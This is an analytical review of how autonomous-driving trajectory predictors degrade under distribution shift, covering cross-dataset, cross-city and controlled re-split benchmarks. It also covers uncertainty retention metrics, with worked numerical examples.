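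Yao and colleagues trained two versions of the small network. The focal version concentrates on the one road user that the benchmark scores, and it predicts a single path for each of the others, as Forecast-MAE does. The all-agents version predicts several paths for each road user and gives all road users equal weight, as QCNet does. The first two columns of results come from the 2024 paper. Yao and colleagues ran the reverse test in 2025, and some of those errors are calculated here from the increases they reported. Each cell shows minFDE in metres, first on the dataset used for training and then on the other dataset.

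| Predictor | Parameters | Argoverse 2 → Waymo | Degradation | Waymo → Argoverse 2 | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 7.6 million | 0.70 → 1.02 | 45% | 0.70 → 1.21 | 74% |
| Forecast-MAE | 1.9 million | 0.79 → 1.54 | 94% | 0.83 → 1.37 | 65% |
| Polynomial, focal | 0.345 million | 0.87 → 1.38 | 59% | 0.83 → 1.33 | 62% |
| Polynomial, all agents | 0.334 million | 0.92 → 1.15 | 25% | 0.80 → 1.20 | 49% |

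Network size cannot be the main reason for the differences in degradation, although the smallest network degraded least in both directions. In the first test, Forecast-MAE degraded about twice as much as QCNet, which is four times larger. The two polynomial networks are nearly the same size, yet one degraded by 59% and the other by 25%. Yao and colleagues also shrank QCNet and Forecast-MAE to 413,000 and 313,000 parameters, and the polynomial network still degraded less on the new dataset.

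How the models learned from other road users mattered more. Training QCNet only on the road users scored by the benchmark increased its degradation from *Argoverse 2* to Waymo from 45% to 78%. Additional training data did not always reduce the degradation. Mirroring every scene, so that left turns become right turns, slightly lowered the focal network's minFDE for a single predicted path on *Argoverse 2*, from 2.56 to 2.50 metres, but raised it on Waymo, from 3.45 to 3.53 metres.

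The polynomial format probably helped too, though perhaps partly by removing differences between the datasets. Before training and testing, the team split long lanes until a cubic curve fitted each piece to within 0.1 metres, and smoothed the tracks using estimates of the measurement noise. The other predictors used less processed maps and tracks, so some of the advantage may come from better data conversion rather than better modelling of traffic.

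Although QCNet degraded more, it still had the lowest minFDE on Waymo with six predicted paths, at 1.02 metres against 1.15 for the best polynomial network. With only one path allowed, QCNet did worse, at 3.37 metres against 2.94.

Yao and colleagues had expected training on Waymo, which has more than twice as many examples, to make the models more robust. They were surprised when the all-agents polynomial network degraded by 49% instead of 25%, and they suggested that *Argoverse 2* is harder or noisier. Their figures support the view that the test data explain much of this. Compared with a model trained on the same dataset it is tested on, the *Argoverse 2* model has 43% higher error on Waymo, and the Waymo model has 30% higher error on *Argoverse 2*. For Forecast-MAE and the focal network, this gap is also smaller when they are trained on Waymo.

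QCNet is the exception, with an excess of 46% on Waymo and 73% on *Argoverse 2*. For training on Waymo, the team had to limit it to 50 road users and 80 map elements per scene to fit it into memory, which may explain its poor transfer. The two directions of transfer are also not perfectly matched, because the models trained on *Argoverse 2* learned to predict six seconds ahead and those trained on Waymo only 4.1.

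### Does the view from a drone explain the gap?

Most large driving datasets come from sensors on cars, which can't detect road users hidden behind other vehicles. A drone can film a whole junction, so it can record complete tracks. For *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) filmed six busy sites in Taiwan from heights of 100 to 120 metres. Their dataset has 17.5 hours of video and about 65,400 tracks, 70% of them from pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and scooter riders. Scooters outnumber cars, and their riders weave between lanes and overtake in ways that rarely appear in American datasets.

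Using the UniTraj procedure, Chen and colleagues trained MTR and Wayformer on nuScenes, Waymo, HetroD and SinD, a drone dataset of Chinese junctions, and tested them on each. For Waymo they used 30% of the training data. These are the Brier-FDE results for MTR, followed by those for Wayformer with training data recorded from cars:

| Tested on | MTR trained on nuScenes | MTR trained on Waymo | MTR trained on SinD | MTR trained on HetroD | Wayformer trained on nuScenes | Wayformer trained on Waymo |
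|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.95 | 4.01 | 16.07 | 21.39 | 2.99 | 2.67 |
| Waymo | 10.43 | 2.28 | 26.34 | 26.49 | 8.79 | 2.20 |
| SinD | 5.14 | 4.26 | 2.06 | 3.71 | 5.23 | 3.53 |
| HetroD | 6.76 | 6.71 | 3.30 | 0.44 | 9.37 | 10.75 |

On HetroD, the model trained on another drone dataset had about half the error of the models trained on data recorded from cars. Models trained on drone data failed badly on nuScenes and Waymo, which were recorded from cars.

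Chen and colleagues argue that viewing geometry drives the shift. They first checked whether MTR's anchors could explain it. MTR looks for likely endpoints around a fixed list of anchors, which researchers obtain by grouping the endpoints in the training data, so anchors that suit scooters at a junction may not suit cars on a wide road. But a large gap remained after the team gave MTR anchors from the test dataset.

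That makes the anchors an unlikely explanation, but it is weak evidence that viewing geometry is the cause, because the two drone datasets have much else in common. Pedestrians and riders make up 62% of road users in SinD and 70% in HetroD, compared with 12% in Waymo and 20% in nuScenes. MTR's errors on a filtered set of HetroD cases suggest that the mix of road users matters. Training on SinD instead of Waymo lowered the Brier-FDE from 8.69 to 4.63 for two-wheelers, but only from 3.64 to 2.55 for vehicles. If the camera's position were the main cause, vehicles should have benefited more from the switch to drone data.

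HetroD's small number of sites may also explain the failures on Waymo and nuScenes. When Chen and colleagues tested on HetroD sites left out of training, MTR's Brier-FDE rose from 0.44 to 1.17 and Wayformer's from 0.75 to 1.53, although the drone, the labelling and the country stayed the same. Training on the morning rush and testing on late-morning traffic at the same sites made almost no difference (0.42 for MTR and 0.76 for Wayformer). The predictors seem to have relied heavily on the layout of particular junctions, which would make their predictions worse on American streets whatever the camera angle.

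Testing at new sites raised MTR's error by 0.73. The SinD model's error was 2.86 higher than that of the model trained at the same HetroD sites, so a change of streets might account for about a quarter of that gap. This estimate is rough because the held-out sites may be harder or easier than the others. The rest of the gap would include the effects of differences between Chinese and Taiwanese traffic and differences in recording and labelling.

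### Can the similarity of two datasets predict transfer?

Training and testing on every pair of datasets takes a lot of computation, and a company entering a new region may have few labelled scenes there. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the data alone how well a model trained on one dataset would work on another. They used 24 datasets of cars, pedestrians and mixed traffic, recorded from vehicles, drones and fixed cameras.

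They first converted all the tracks to ten positions per second and trained one network on the 24 datasets together. For each road user, the network compresses the past movement, the neighbours and any map into 32 numbers, called an embedding. During training, the network has to reconstruct the past and predict the future from the embedding, so the embedding has to retain information about how people move as well as where they are.

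The team then summarised each dataset by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its embeddings. The covariance combines differences between scenes with differences between road users in the same scene. Treating each dataset as a multivariate normal distribution, they measured how badly the training data $t$ cover the test data $e$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(e\,\|\,t)=\tfrac12\left[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_t^{-1}\Sigma_e)+(\mu_t-\mu_e)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}(\mu_t-\mu_e)-32+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_t}{\det\Sigma_e}\right].$$

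The divergence is large when the test data vary in ways that the training data hardly do. It also depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. It was 358 when the training data came from Waymo and the test data from nuScenes, and 36,602 when the two were swapped. This fits the UniTraj finding that models trained on Waymo perform better on nuScenes than models trained on nuScenes do on Waymo.

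Finally, the team trained a reduced QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the 23 others, which gave 552 pairs. The rank correlation between the divergence and minADE over three seconds was 0.811, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was only 0.624 for a ratio of average speeds and below 0.5 for three other measures of distance between the embeddings.

The correlation overstates how well the method predicts the effect of shift. Errors in metres are larger for faster traffic, so the correlation may come partly from identifying datasets that are hard for every model. The team also chose the embedding size and covariance settings using the correlation on these same pairs. Other embedding sizes gave correlations of 0.736 to 0.781. The 552 pairs are drawn from 24 datasets, so they are not independent.

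A second experiment avoids the problem of hard targets by comparing different training datasets on the same test data. For 83% of the targets, the dataset with the lowest divergence was among the three best choices. Its error averaged 21% above that of the best choice, compared with 70% for the dataset with the closest average speed and 243% for the largest dataset. This is good evidence that the divergence can help someone choose a training dataset, at least for this predictor.

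Westny and colleagues also found some exceptions. Only models trained on the first version of Argoverse or on Lyft's dataset transferred reasonably well to Waymo. Several of the models trained on vehicle data, including motorway recordings, predicted pedestrians' paths surprisingly well. The team warns against reading much into this, because pedestrians move slowly and one of six predicted paths is likely to end up near them.

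The embeddings also suggest that the camera's position may not play a large role. Several drone datasets, including SinD, lay close to nuScenes and other datasets recorded from cars. In a version that left three datasets out of the embedding's training, the divergence of nuScenes from SinD was 37, compared with 136 from Argoverse 2. The low divergence from SinD is hard to reconcile with the Brier-FDE of 16.07 that Chen and colleagues measured when they transferred MTR from SinD to nuScenes. However, the two teams used different predictors and conversion software, and a difference in conversion alone could have a large effect on the errors.

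### How much of the gap is new traffic?

Changing the city inside one dataset keeps the sensors, labelling and format much the same. Feng and colleagues did this with nuPlan, a planning dataset, by training AutoBot on 10,000 examples from one city at a time. Their Brier-FDE results were:

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
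| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The predictor had 23% to 104% more error in a new city than when it was trained there. In the test with 30,000 examples from each of three datasets, where the sensors and labelling also changed, the same predictor had 31% to 114% more error than when it was trained on the dataset used for testing. A change of city alone can therefore produce gaps about as large as those between datasets. Driving on the left in Singapore accounts for some of the larger figures, but the Boston model also had 71% more error in Pittsburgh than the Pittsburgh model did. Models trained on so few examples may be unusually sensitive to a change of city.

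With more training data, moving a predictor between countries did much less harm in one direction. Demmler and colleagues divided the L4 dataset by location and trained QCNet on each part. In Sunnyvale, the Stuttgart model's minFDE was 0.71 metres, the same as the local model's. In Stuttgart, the Sunnyvale model's error was 1.78 metres, two and a half times the local model's 0.71. The Sunnyvale part is smaller and has more motorway driving, so the model trained there learned from less varied traffic. Differences between German and American driving habits can't explain why the results were so different in the two directions. Training on both places lowered the error in Sunnyvale to 0.58 metres, so the Stuttgart model's error there was 22% above what QCNet could achieve.

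The gap was wider between the L4 dataset and *Argoverse 2*, although Demmler and colleagues had built L4 in the same format. On L4, the model trained on *Argoverse 2* had a minFDE of 1.37 metres, about twice the 0.69 metres of the model trained on L4. On *Argoverse 2*, the L4 model's minFDE was 0.99 metres, 65% more than the 0.60 metres of the model trained on *Argoverse 2*. The two datasets still divide lanes into segments differently, and their traffic also differs. L4 has country roads, many roundabouts and speeds up to 150 km/h, while *Argoverse 2* concentrates on city driving up to about 70 km/h. In one roundabout, the model trained on *Argoverse 2* had trouble keeping its predicted paths on the road.

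New traffic alone can therefore cause a large gap, but none of these experiments reliably measures how much of the gap is due to sensors, labelling and format. Researchers could measure this by recording the same junction at the same time from a car and a drone, processing the two recordings separately, and testing one predictor on both. An easier test, in line with what Yao and colleagues propose, would be to add known amounts of noise to the cleaner Waymo tracks and see how quickly the error approaches that on *Argoverse 2*.

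## Do driving predictors cope with unfamiliar kinds of scenario?

Researchers can test predictors on unfamiliar scenarios by re-splitting a single dataset. They describe each scenario by a chosen property, such as the shape of its roads, and hold out the scenarios at one end of the range for testing. The sensors and format stay the same, so a rise in error is easier to link to the chosen property than it would be with a second dataset, and nobody has to record new data.

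Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *ControlledShifts*, describe re-splitting with two functions:

$$e = c(s), \qquad f(e) \in \{\text{seen}, \text{unseen}\}.$$

The characterisation function $c$ turns a scenario $s$ into a description $e$, which can be a number or a list of numbers. The splitting function $f$ compares that description with those of the other scenarios and assigns the scenario to training and validation (seen) or holds it out for testing (unseen). For example, $c$ could count pedestrians, and $f$ could hold out the 15% of scenarios with the most. Earlier studies differ mainly in their choice of $c$.

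### Roads with an unfamiliar shape

Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, re-split the first version of Argoverse by road geometry. They described each of 245,414 scenarios by 21 features, such as how sharply the lanes bend, compressed these to two numbers, and grouped the scenarios into ten clusters. They used seven clusters for training and validation and the other three, which held 27% of the scenarios, for testing.

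The models had to predict three seconds of movement from two seconds of history. For the three strongest networks, minFDE rose by 5% to 15%. LaneGCN went from 1.10 to 1.16 metres and HiVT from 1.21 to 1.38. The error of a method that looks for similar recorded trajectories rose far more, from 1.39 to 3.75 metres. A simple recurrent network's error rose by only 7%, but it was above 4 metres on both sets.

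Ye and colleagues then switched to Frenet coordinates, which give a vehicle's position as its distance along a lane's centre line and its sideways offset from that line. In these coordinates, a car following a bend looks much like a car on a straight road. At a junction with several centre lines, the method picks the one that best matches the position and shape of the vehicle's past path.

With these coordinates, the three networks degraded by less than 2%. HiVT's minFDE rose 2% on familiar roads but fell 9% on unfamiliar ones. The result also suggests that the held-out roads were not much harder in themselves. If they had been, changing the coordinates would probably not have removed nearly the whole gap.

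### Road users that should not matter

A predictor should not change its forecast because of a parked car on a distant side street. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, tested this by deleting road users from existing scenes, a perturbation rather than a re-split. Five people watched each 20-second recording in Waymo's validation data and marked every road user who might influence how a human would drive the recording car. The team kept every road user marked by at least one of the five, which left an average of 13% of the road users in a scene.

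The recording car's true path should stay the same after the deletions, so an ideal predictor would give the same forecast. Roelofs and colleagues tested six models based on three designs and reported changes in minADE of 25% to 38%. These figures are easy to misread, because they come from the average absolute change per scene:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\text{minADE}_i^{\text{deleted}}-\text{minADE}_i^{\text{original}}\big|.$$

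Suppose the error rises from 0.3 to 0.5 metres in one scene and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in another. The average error stays the same, but this measure gives 0.2 metres, or 50% of the average. In the experiment, average minADE rose by only 2% to 8%, and the forecasts of one model, MultiPath++, improved in 43% of scenes. Deleting irrelevant road users therefore changed the error in individual scenes much more than it raised the average error.

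Some individual failures were still serious. In one scene, the model predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road once the other vehicles were gone. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that predictors may use other road users to work out where the road is, even though they receive a map.

The effect is larger when the deletions leave the scene emptier. When the team deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average absolute change in minADE fell from 0.131 to 0.051 metres. Deleting the relevant ones changed it by 0.145 metres, so the models did give them more weight. Nearly empty scenes may be rare in the training data, in which case the deletions themselves cause a distribution shift.

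### Scenarios closer to a collision

Collisions are rare in recorded traffic, so a test set of real crashes would be tiny. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023), in *SafeShift*, looked instead for near misses and for dangers that someone avoided in time. They gave each road user $i$ a score:

$$\text{score}_i=\sum_{v} w_v \max_t v_t^{(i)}+\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_{u} w_u\max_t u_t^{(i,j)}.$$

The features $v$ describe one road user, for example their acceleration or how far they exceed the speed limit. The features $u$ describe a pair, for example how soon the two would collide or how hard one would have to brake. The weights $w$ set how much each feature counts, and the maximum takes each feature's value at its most dangerous moment.

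A driver who brakes early may get a low score even if the situation was dangerous. The team therefore calculated a second score, assuming that the road user continues along the lane at constant speed, as a distracted driver might, while everyone else moves as recorded. They then used the higher of the two scores. The score for the whole scene gives more weight to road users near those whose movements are to be predicted, and adjusts for the number of road users present.

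Stoler and colleagues held out the highest-scoring 20% of about 170,000 Waymo scenarios. MTR's displacement error (minFDE) was 1.59 metres on both the in-distribution and the shifted data, but its collision rate, a measure closer to safety, rose 127%, from 0.044 to 0.100. The collision rate is the average number of collisions between a predicted path and the recorded paths of others.

MTR could have been as accurate as before and still have produced many more collisions, so the rise in collisions does not show that it predicted these scenarios less well. The collision rate of the recorded paths themselves rose from 0.005 to 0.017, partly because collisions were one of the features in the score. When road users pass close to each other, a predicted path that is 1.59 metres off is also more likely to involve a collision.

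The team tried to reduce the collisions by giving high-scoring road users more weight in training and favouring predicted paths that avoid others. MTR's collision rate on the shifted data fell by 14%, but its minFDE rose to 1.91 metres. Adding Frenet coordinates made almost no difference. The team kept the ordinary coordinates as well, and the Waymo data include pedestrians and cyclists, who often don't follow lanes.

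Stoler and colleagues repeated the road-geometry clustering on Waymo. MTR's minFDE rose by only 3% and its collision rate fell by 15%, so a scenario can have unusual road geometry without being especially dangerous.

### New combinations of conditions

A single safety score combines so many features that it does not show what was unfamiliar about a scenario. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) instead gives each road user two labels, an ego context and a social context. The ego context covers the road user's own movement, lane and nearby signs or crossings, while the social context covers the positions and movements of others. *LongComp* compresses each set of features with a small network and sorts the results into 11 groups. It uses only the observed history, whereas the safety score in *SafeShift* also uses the recorded future.

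This let them test two kinds of shift. In the closed-world test, both labels appear in the training data, but never together. For instance, a model might have seen cars turning left and cars with a cyclist close behind, but no left-turning car with a cyclist close behind. In the open-world test, at least one of the labels is missing from the training data. The team held out the contexts where a Kalman filter made the largest errors.

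A small version of MTR trained on each split degraded by 5.0% in the closed world and 14.7% in the open world, averaged over minADE, minFDE and Brier-FDE. Greater difficulty probably does not explain the difference between the two tests, because the Kalman filter's error was about 20% higher on the test set than on the validation set in both cases, and MTR's scores gave easy and hard cases equal weight. A wholly new condition seems to have worsened MTR's predictions more than a new combination of familiar conditions.

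Both figures may be too low because the data was split by road user. Two cars from the same scene can be divided between the training and test sets, so the model may have already trained on some of the test surroundings.

*LongComp* also reports that two additions to MTR reduced the gaps to 2.8% in the closed world and 11.5% in the open world. Both figures compare the modified model's error on shifted data with the original model's error on in-distribution data. Compared with its own in-distribution error, the modified model degraded by about 7% and 13% respectively. Its closed-world degradation was larger than the original model's because the additions helped more on familiar combinations than on new ones, where minFDE fell from 4.99 to 4.84 metres.

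### Three shifts in the same data

These studies used different scenarios, models and measures, so their results do not show which shift is worst. Navarro and colleagues included three shifts in one benchmark suite built from about 45,000 Waymo scenarios. For each shift, they used 70% of the scenarios for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. For comparison, they also made a uniform split, which assigns scenarios at random in the same proportions.

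The background-agents benchmark uses the human labels from *Causal Agents*. Here $c$ counts the road users that no labeler marked as relevant to the recording car, and $f$ holds out the 15% of scenarios with the highest $c$. The team then deletes the unmarked road users from the test scenarios.

In the safety benchmark, $c$ is a version of the *SafeShift* score focused on danger to the recording car, and $f$ again holds out the top 15%. *ScenarioCharacterization* (Navarro, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a toolkit that calculates such scores for Waymo, *Argoverse 2* and nuPlan, with extra weight for interactions with pedestrians and cyclists. The toolkit recalibrates its thresholds and weights for each dataset, so the same score may indicate different levels of danger in different datasets.

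For the road-layout benchmark, $c$ turns the map into a network of connected points and summarises the network's structure by calculating how heat would spread through it. The benchmark sorts these summaries into ten clusters and holds out the clusters most clearly separated from the rest. This tests models on simpler roads than they were trained on, because the held-out maps are mostly long, straight roads with few crossings, while the training maps have more complicated junctions.

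The team tested four predictors: AutoBot (1.5 million parameters), SceneTransformer (7.6 million), Wayformer (15.1 million) and a reduced MTR (27.2 million). They also trained a naive model, a small network that receives only the recording car's past movement, without a map or other road users. The table gives minFDE in metres on the validation data, then on the test data, with the degradation in brackets.

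| Model | Uniform | Background agents | Safety | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 2.52 → 2.50 (−1%) | 2.63 → 3.34 (27%) | 2.76 → 3.35 (21%) | 2.53 → 3.46 (37%) |
| SceneTransformer | 4.28 → 4.33 (1%) | 4.43 → 5.45 (23%) | 3.83 → 4.14 (8%) | 3.88 → 4.56 (17%) |
| Wayformer | 2.31 → 2.33 (1%) | 2.43 → 2.94 (21%) | 2.11 → 2.36 (11%) | 2.72 → 2.93 (8%) |
| MTR | 3.32 → 3.32 (0%) | 3.24 → 3.93 (21%) | 3.19 → 3.52 (11%) | 3.24 → 3.49 (8%) |
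| Naive model | 10.56 → 10.69 (1%) | 11.36 → 12.76 (12%) | 10.96 → 11.29 (3%) | 8.04 → 7.68 (−5%) |
| Mean of all five | 0.6% | 21.1% | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| Mean without the naive model | 0.4% | 23.3% | 12.9% | 17.4% |
| Mean change in collision rate | −0.2% | −21.9% | +25.6% | −5.4% |

All four full predictors got worse under every shift, though mostly by less than predictors do when moved from one dataset to another. The published means understate the four predictors' degradation because they also include the naive model.

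The safety benchmark in *ControlledShifts* has the smallest mean rise in minFDE but the only rise in mean collision rate. This partly agrees with *SafeShift*, although MTR's minFDE rose by 11% in *ControlledShifts* and did not rise in *SafeShift*. That discrepancy could be because the two studies define danger differently or because MTR had far fewer training scenarios in *ControlledShifts*.

### How the quality and stability scores work

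Navarro and colleagues combine the results into two scores. Both divide a reference error by the predictor's own error, so a value above 1 means that the predictor did better than the reference. For one measure $m$, the score is the geometric mean of this ratio on the seen and unseen data:

$$\rho^{(m)}=\sqrt{\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{seen}}}{m_{\text{seen}}}\cdot\frac{m^{\text{ref}}_{\text{unseen}}}{m_{\text{unseen}}}}.$$

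The reference for quality is the naive model on the same benchmark, and the reference for stability is the same predictor trained and tested on the uniform split. The team averages $\rho^{(m)}$ over five measures (Brier-FDE, minFDE, minADE, miss rate and collision rate) and then over the three benchmarks.

Wayformer's minFDE on the road-layout benchmark shows how this works. The naive model's errors were 8.042 and 7.676 metres, and Wayformer's were 2.717 and 2.934, so the minFDE part of its quality score is

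$$\sqrt{\frac{8.042}{2.717}\cdot\frac{7.676}{2.934}}\approx 2.78.$$

On the uniform split, Wayformer's errors were 2.306 and 2.327 metres, which gives the minFDE part of its stability score:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.306}{2.717}\cdot\frac{2.327}{2.934}}\approx 0.82.$$

A model can have low stability without degrading much on unseen roads. Wayformer's minFDE rose by only 8% from the seen to the unseen roads. Its stability is low mainly because its error was already 18% higher on the seen roads than on the uniform validation data.

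The next table gives the scores averaged over the benchmarks, calculated from the published score for each. The last column leaves out road layout.

| Model | Quality | Stability | Stability without road layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.946 | 0.975 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.843 | 0.806 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.971 | 0.966 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.034 | 0.954 |

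The quality and stability rankings are almost the reverse of each other. One reason is that accurate predictors get their low error by using the map and other road users, and the benchmarks change both. The naive model ignores them, so an unfamiliar map doesn't affect its predictions. Measuring stability as a ratio widens the gap, because an extra half metre raises the error by about 22% for Wayformer but only 5% for the naive model.

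Navarro and colleagues take the near reversal as a sign that the scores measure different aspects of robustness. But the reversal depends heavily on the naive model's result for road layout. Without that benchmark, the naive model drops from first to fourth in stability, and Wayformer rises from fourth to second. AutoBot is then the only model that ranks high for quality and low for stability.

AutoBot's minADE is also oddly high relative to its minFDE: almost as high on the uniform split and higher on the safety benchmark. Errors normally grow with time, so minADE should be well below minFDE, and for the other three predictors it is less than half. There may be a problem with how the team trained or scored AutoBot, which would also cast doubt on its unusually low collision rate.

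### Could chance explain some of the differences?

The team trained each model once per benchmark and concluded that the shift caused all the differences in the results. A single training run cannot support that conclusion, because a network's random starting values can also change its errors.

The naive model's results suggest this variation could be large. The uniform and road-layout splits contain the same 45,000 or so scenarios, so they are equally difficult overall, and the model's average error over all the scenarios should be similar whichever split it trained on. But the error was about 10.6 metres in the uniform run and 8.0 metres in the road-layout run.

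Every predictor's quality score depends on the naive model's error. If the naive model had made the same errors on road layout as on the uniform split, the minFDE part of Wayformer's quality score would have been about 3.76 instead of 2.78. The quality scores on road layout may therefore be low because the naive model happened to do unusually well there.

Wayformer's low stability may also be partly due to chance. Compared with the uniform validation split, minFDE on the seen roads was 18% higher for Wayformer, almost the same for AutoBot, 2% lower for MTR and 9% lower for SceneTransformer. If the seen roads were harder, the other models should also have done worse on them.

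Poh and colleagues trained two of the driving planners in their study three times each. They also recalculated the results on 2,000 random resamples of whole drives to see how much the choice of test scenes mattered. The stability scores for MTR, Wayformer and SceneTransformer are within 0.05 of each other, so their ranking could easily change if the models were retrained or the test drives resampled in the same way.

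### Were the scenarios unfamiliar or just harder?

As with a held-out city, some of the rise in error could come from harder test scenarios. The naive model's error is a rough guide to this, because the model uses neither the map nor other road users.

On the road-layout benchmark, the naive model's minFDE was 5% lower on the held-out roads, while the four predictors' errors rose by 8% to 37%. This is the best evidence in the suite that unfamiliarity itself makes predictions worse. Motion on straight roads with few crossings should be easy to predict, yet the models with access to the map did worse there. The evidence is not conclusive, because the naive model's minADE stayed about the same and its miss rate rose by 7%.

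The background-agents result is harder to interpret because the benchmark selects crowded scenarios and then deletes road users from them. The deletions cannot affect the naive model, so its 12% rise in error must come from the selection. The four predictors degraded by 21% to 27%, but it is unclear how much of the degradation beyond 12% comes from the deletions. In *Causal Agents*, deletion alone raised average minFDE by 0.5% to 8.5%. The effect could be larger in crowded scenes, where there are more road users to delete. Testing the models on the same crowded scenarios before the deletions would show how much each step contributes.

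The fall in collision rate on this benchmark doesn't show that predictions are safer either, because with most of the road users gone, a predicted path has fewer of them to hit.

Overlapping windows could also distort the results, because Waymo cuts its 9.1-second scenarios from 20-second recordings. Unless the team kept all the windows from one recording in the same split, the training data contain near-copies of some validation scenarios, which would lower the in-distribution error. On the road-layout benchmark, windows from one recording have similar maps and usually fall in the same cluster, so the test set would contain fewer near-copies of training scenarios. Some of the apparent harm from new roads could therefore come from this difference in near-copies.

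The existing splits allow a fairer comparison. Each test set has about 6,750 scenarios and, judging by the overlaps that Navarro and colleagues report, the uniform test set shares about 1,000 of them with each shifted test set. Neither the model trained on the uniform split nor the one trained on the shifted split was trained on these shared scenarios. Researchers could remove any that come from the same recording as a training scenario and score both models on the rest, as Poh and colleagues did with the planners. Training each model several times would then show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance.

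## Can a forecaster tell when its forecasts are unreliable?

The tests so far measure how large a predictor's errors are on average. A self-driving car also needs some indication of whether each forecast is reliable. Malinin and colleagues point out that when uncertainty is high, the car can drive more cautiously or request help from a remote operator. They assume that no training set can cover every condition, so they treat uncertainty estimates as equal in importance to accuracy. Shifted data are a hard test for these estimates, which come from a model fitted to the old conditions and may fail along with the forecasts.

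In Shifts, a forecaster returns predicted paths and a single uncertainty value for each vehicle. The benchmark uses only the order of these values, so their units don't matter.

### The retention curve, built from five forecasts

Suppose a forecaster makes five forecasts with these invented errors and uncertainty values:

| Forecast | Error | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 m | 0.5 |
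| C | 0.6 m | 0.2 |
| D | 1.8 m | 0.3 |
| E | 3.0 m | 0.9 |

The mean error of the five forecasts is 1.20 metres. The first step in building the curve is to replace the most uncertain forecast, E, with the true path, which has no error, and recalculate the mean over all five. The second step is to do the same with B, the next most uncertain forecast. B comes second despite its small error because the order depends only on the uncertainty values.

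| Share of forecasts retained | Forecast just replaced | Mean error over all five |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 1.20 m |
| 80% | E | 0.60 m |
| 60% | B | 0.52 m |
| 40% | D | 0.16 m |
| 20% | C | 0.04 m |
| 0% | A | 0 m |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the error-retention curve. With straight lines between the points, the area under it (R-AUC) is

$$0.2\times\left(\tfrac{1.20}{2}+0.60+0.52+0.16+0.04\right)=0.384.$$

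For $N$ forecasts with errors $e_1,\dots,e_N$, listed from the most certain to the least certain, this becomes

$$\text{R-AUC}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(N-i+\tfrac12\right)e_i.$$

In the example, an error counts nine times as much on the most certain forecast as on the least certain one (4.5 against 0.5).

A better ranking reduces the area. If the uncertainty values had put the forecasts in the order E, D, C, B, A, the area would be 0.320. Lower errors also reduce the area. Halving all five errors and keeping the original ranking gives 0.192. A random ranking gives an area of half the mean error on average, which is 0.60 in this example.

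Smaller errors and better ranking both reduce the area, so a small area doesn't prove that the uncertainty estimates are good. *Shifts 2.0* (2022), which extended the benchmark, notes that an accurate model with uninformative uncertainty can beat a less accurate model with informative uncertainty. In the example, halving the errors and ranking them at random would give an area of 0.30 on average, lower than the 0.320 for the original errors in perfect order. Dividing the area by half the mean error gives a rough measure of the ranking alone, with 100% for a random order. The five forecasts score 64%, and the best possible order would score 53%.

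The curve represents a system that passes its hardest cases to a person who makes no errors, but no remote operator could supply a car's true path for the next five seconds. Much of the curve also describes systems that hand over an impractically large share of their forecasts. Malinin and colleagues therefore also report results at 95% retention, where the system hands over only 5% of cases.

### Forecasts that are good enough

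When most errors are of similar size, the retention area depends mainly on accuracy and hardly at all on the uncertainty ranking, so Malinin and colleagues added a second curve. They call a forecast acceptable if its error is below a fixed threshold, such as one degree for temperature. The uncertainty values then have to separate acceptable forecasts from unacceptable ones.

At each level of retention, precision $P$ is the share of retained forecasts that are acceptable, and recall $R$ is the share of acceptable forecasts that the system retains. The F1 score combines them:

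$$F1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With a threshold of 1 metre, forecasts A, B and C are acceptable. After the system rejects E, three of the four remaining forecasts are acceptable and no acceptable forecast has been rejected, so $P=0.75$, $R=1$ and $F1=0.86$. Rejecting B as well lowers F1 to 0.67, because the system has rejected an acceptable forecast and kept D, an unacceptable one. The F1-retention curve plots these F1 scores against the share of forecasts retained. A larger area under the curve is supposed to be better.

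For vehicles, the threshold is a corrected negative log-likelihood (cNLL) of 25, which the team describes as a deviation of about 1 metre. Under the cNLL formula, a single predicted path given full confidence scores 25 if it is 1 metre off both lengthwise and sideways at all 25 steps.

The F1 area has a flaw that the five forecasts make visible:

| Change to the five forecasts | Error-retention area | F1-retention area |
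|---|---|---|
| None | 0.384 | 0.64 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.320 | 0.71 |
| All errors halved | 0.192 | 0.67 |
| All errors reduced to a quarter | 0.096 | 0.61 |

In the last row every forecast is acceptable, yet the F1 area is the smallest of the four. Rejecting any forecast then means rejecting an acceptable one, which lowers recall over most of the curve. On a large dataset, a forecaster with only acceptable forecasts would have an F1 area of $2(1-\ln 2)$, or about 61%. The F1 area is useful for comparing uncertainty measures on the same set of forecasts, but it can mislead when the forecasts differ.

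### One uncertainty value from an ensemble

The Shifts baselines get their uncertainty values from Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), which *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) introduced for planning a car's own path. Malinin and colleagues adapted it to predict the paths of other vehicles.

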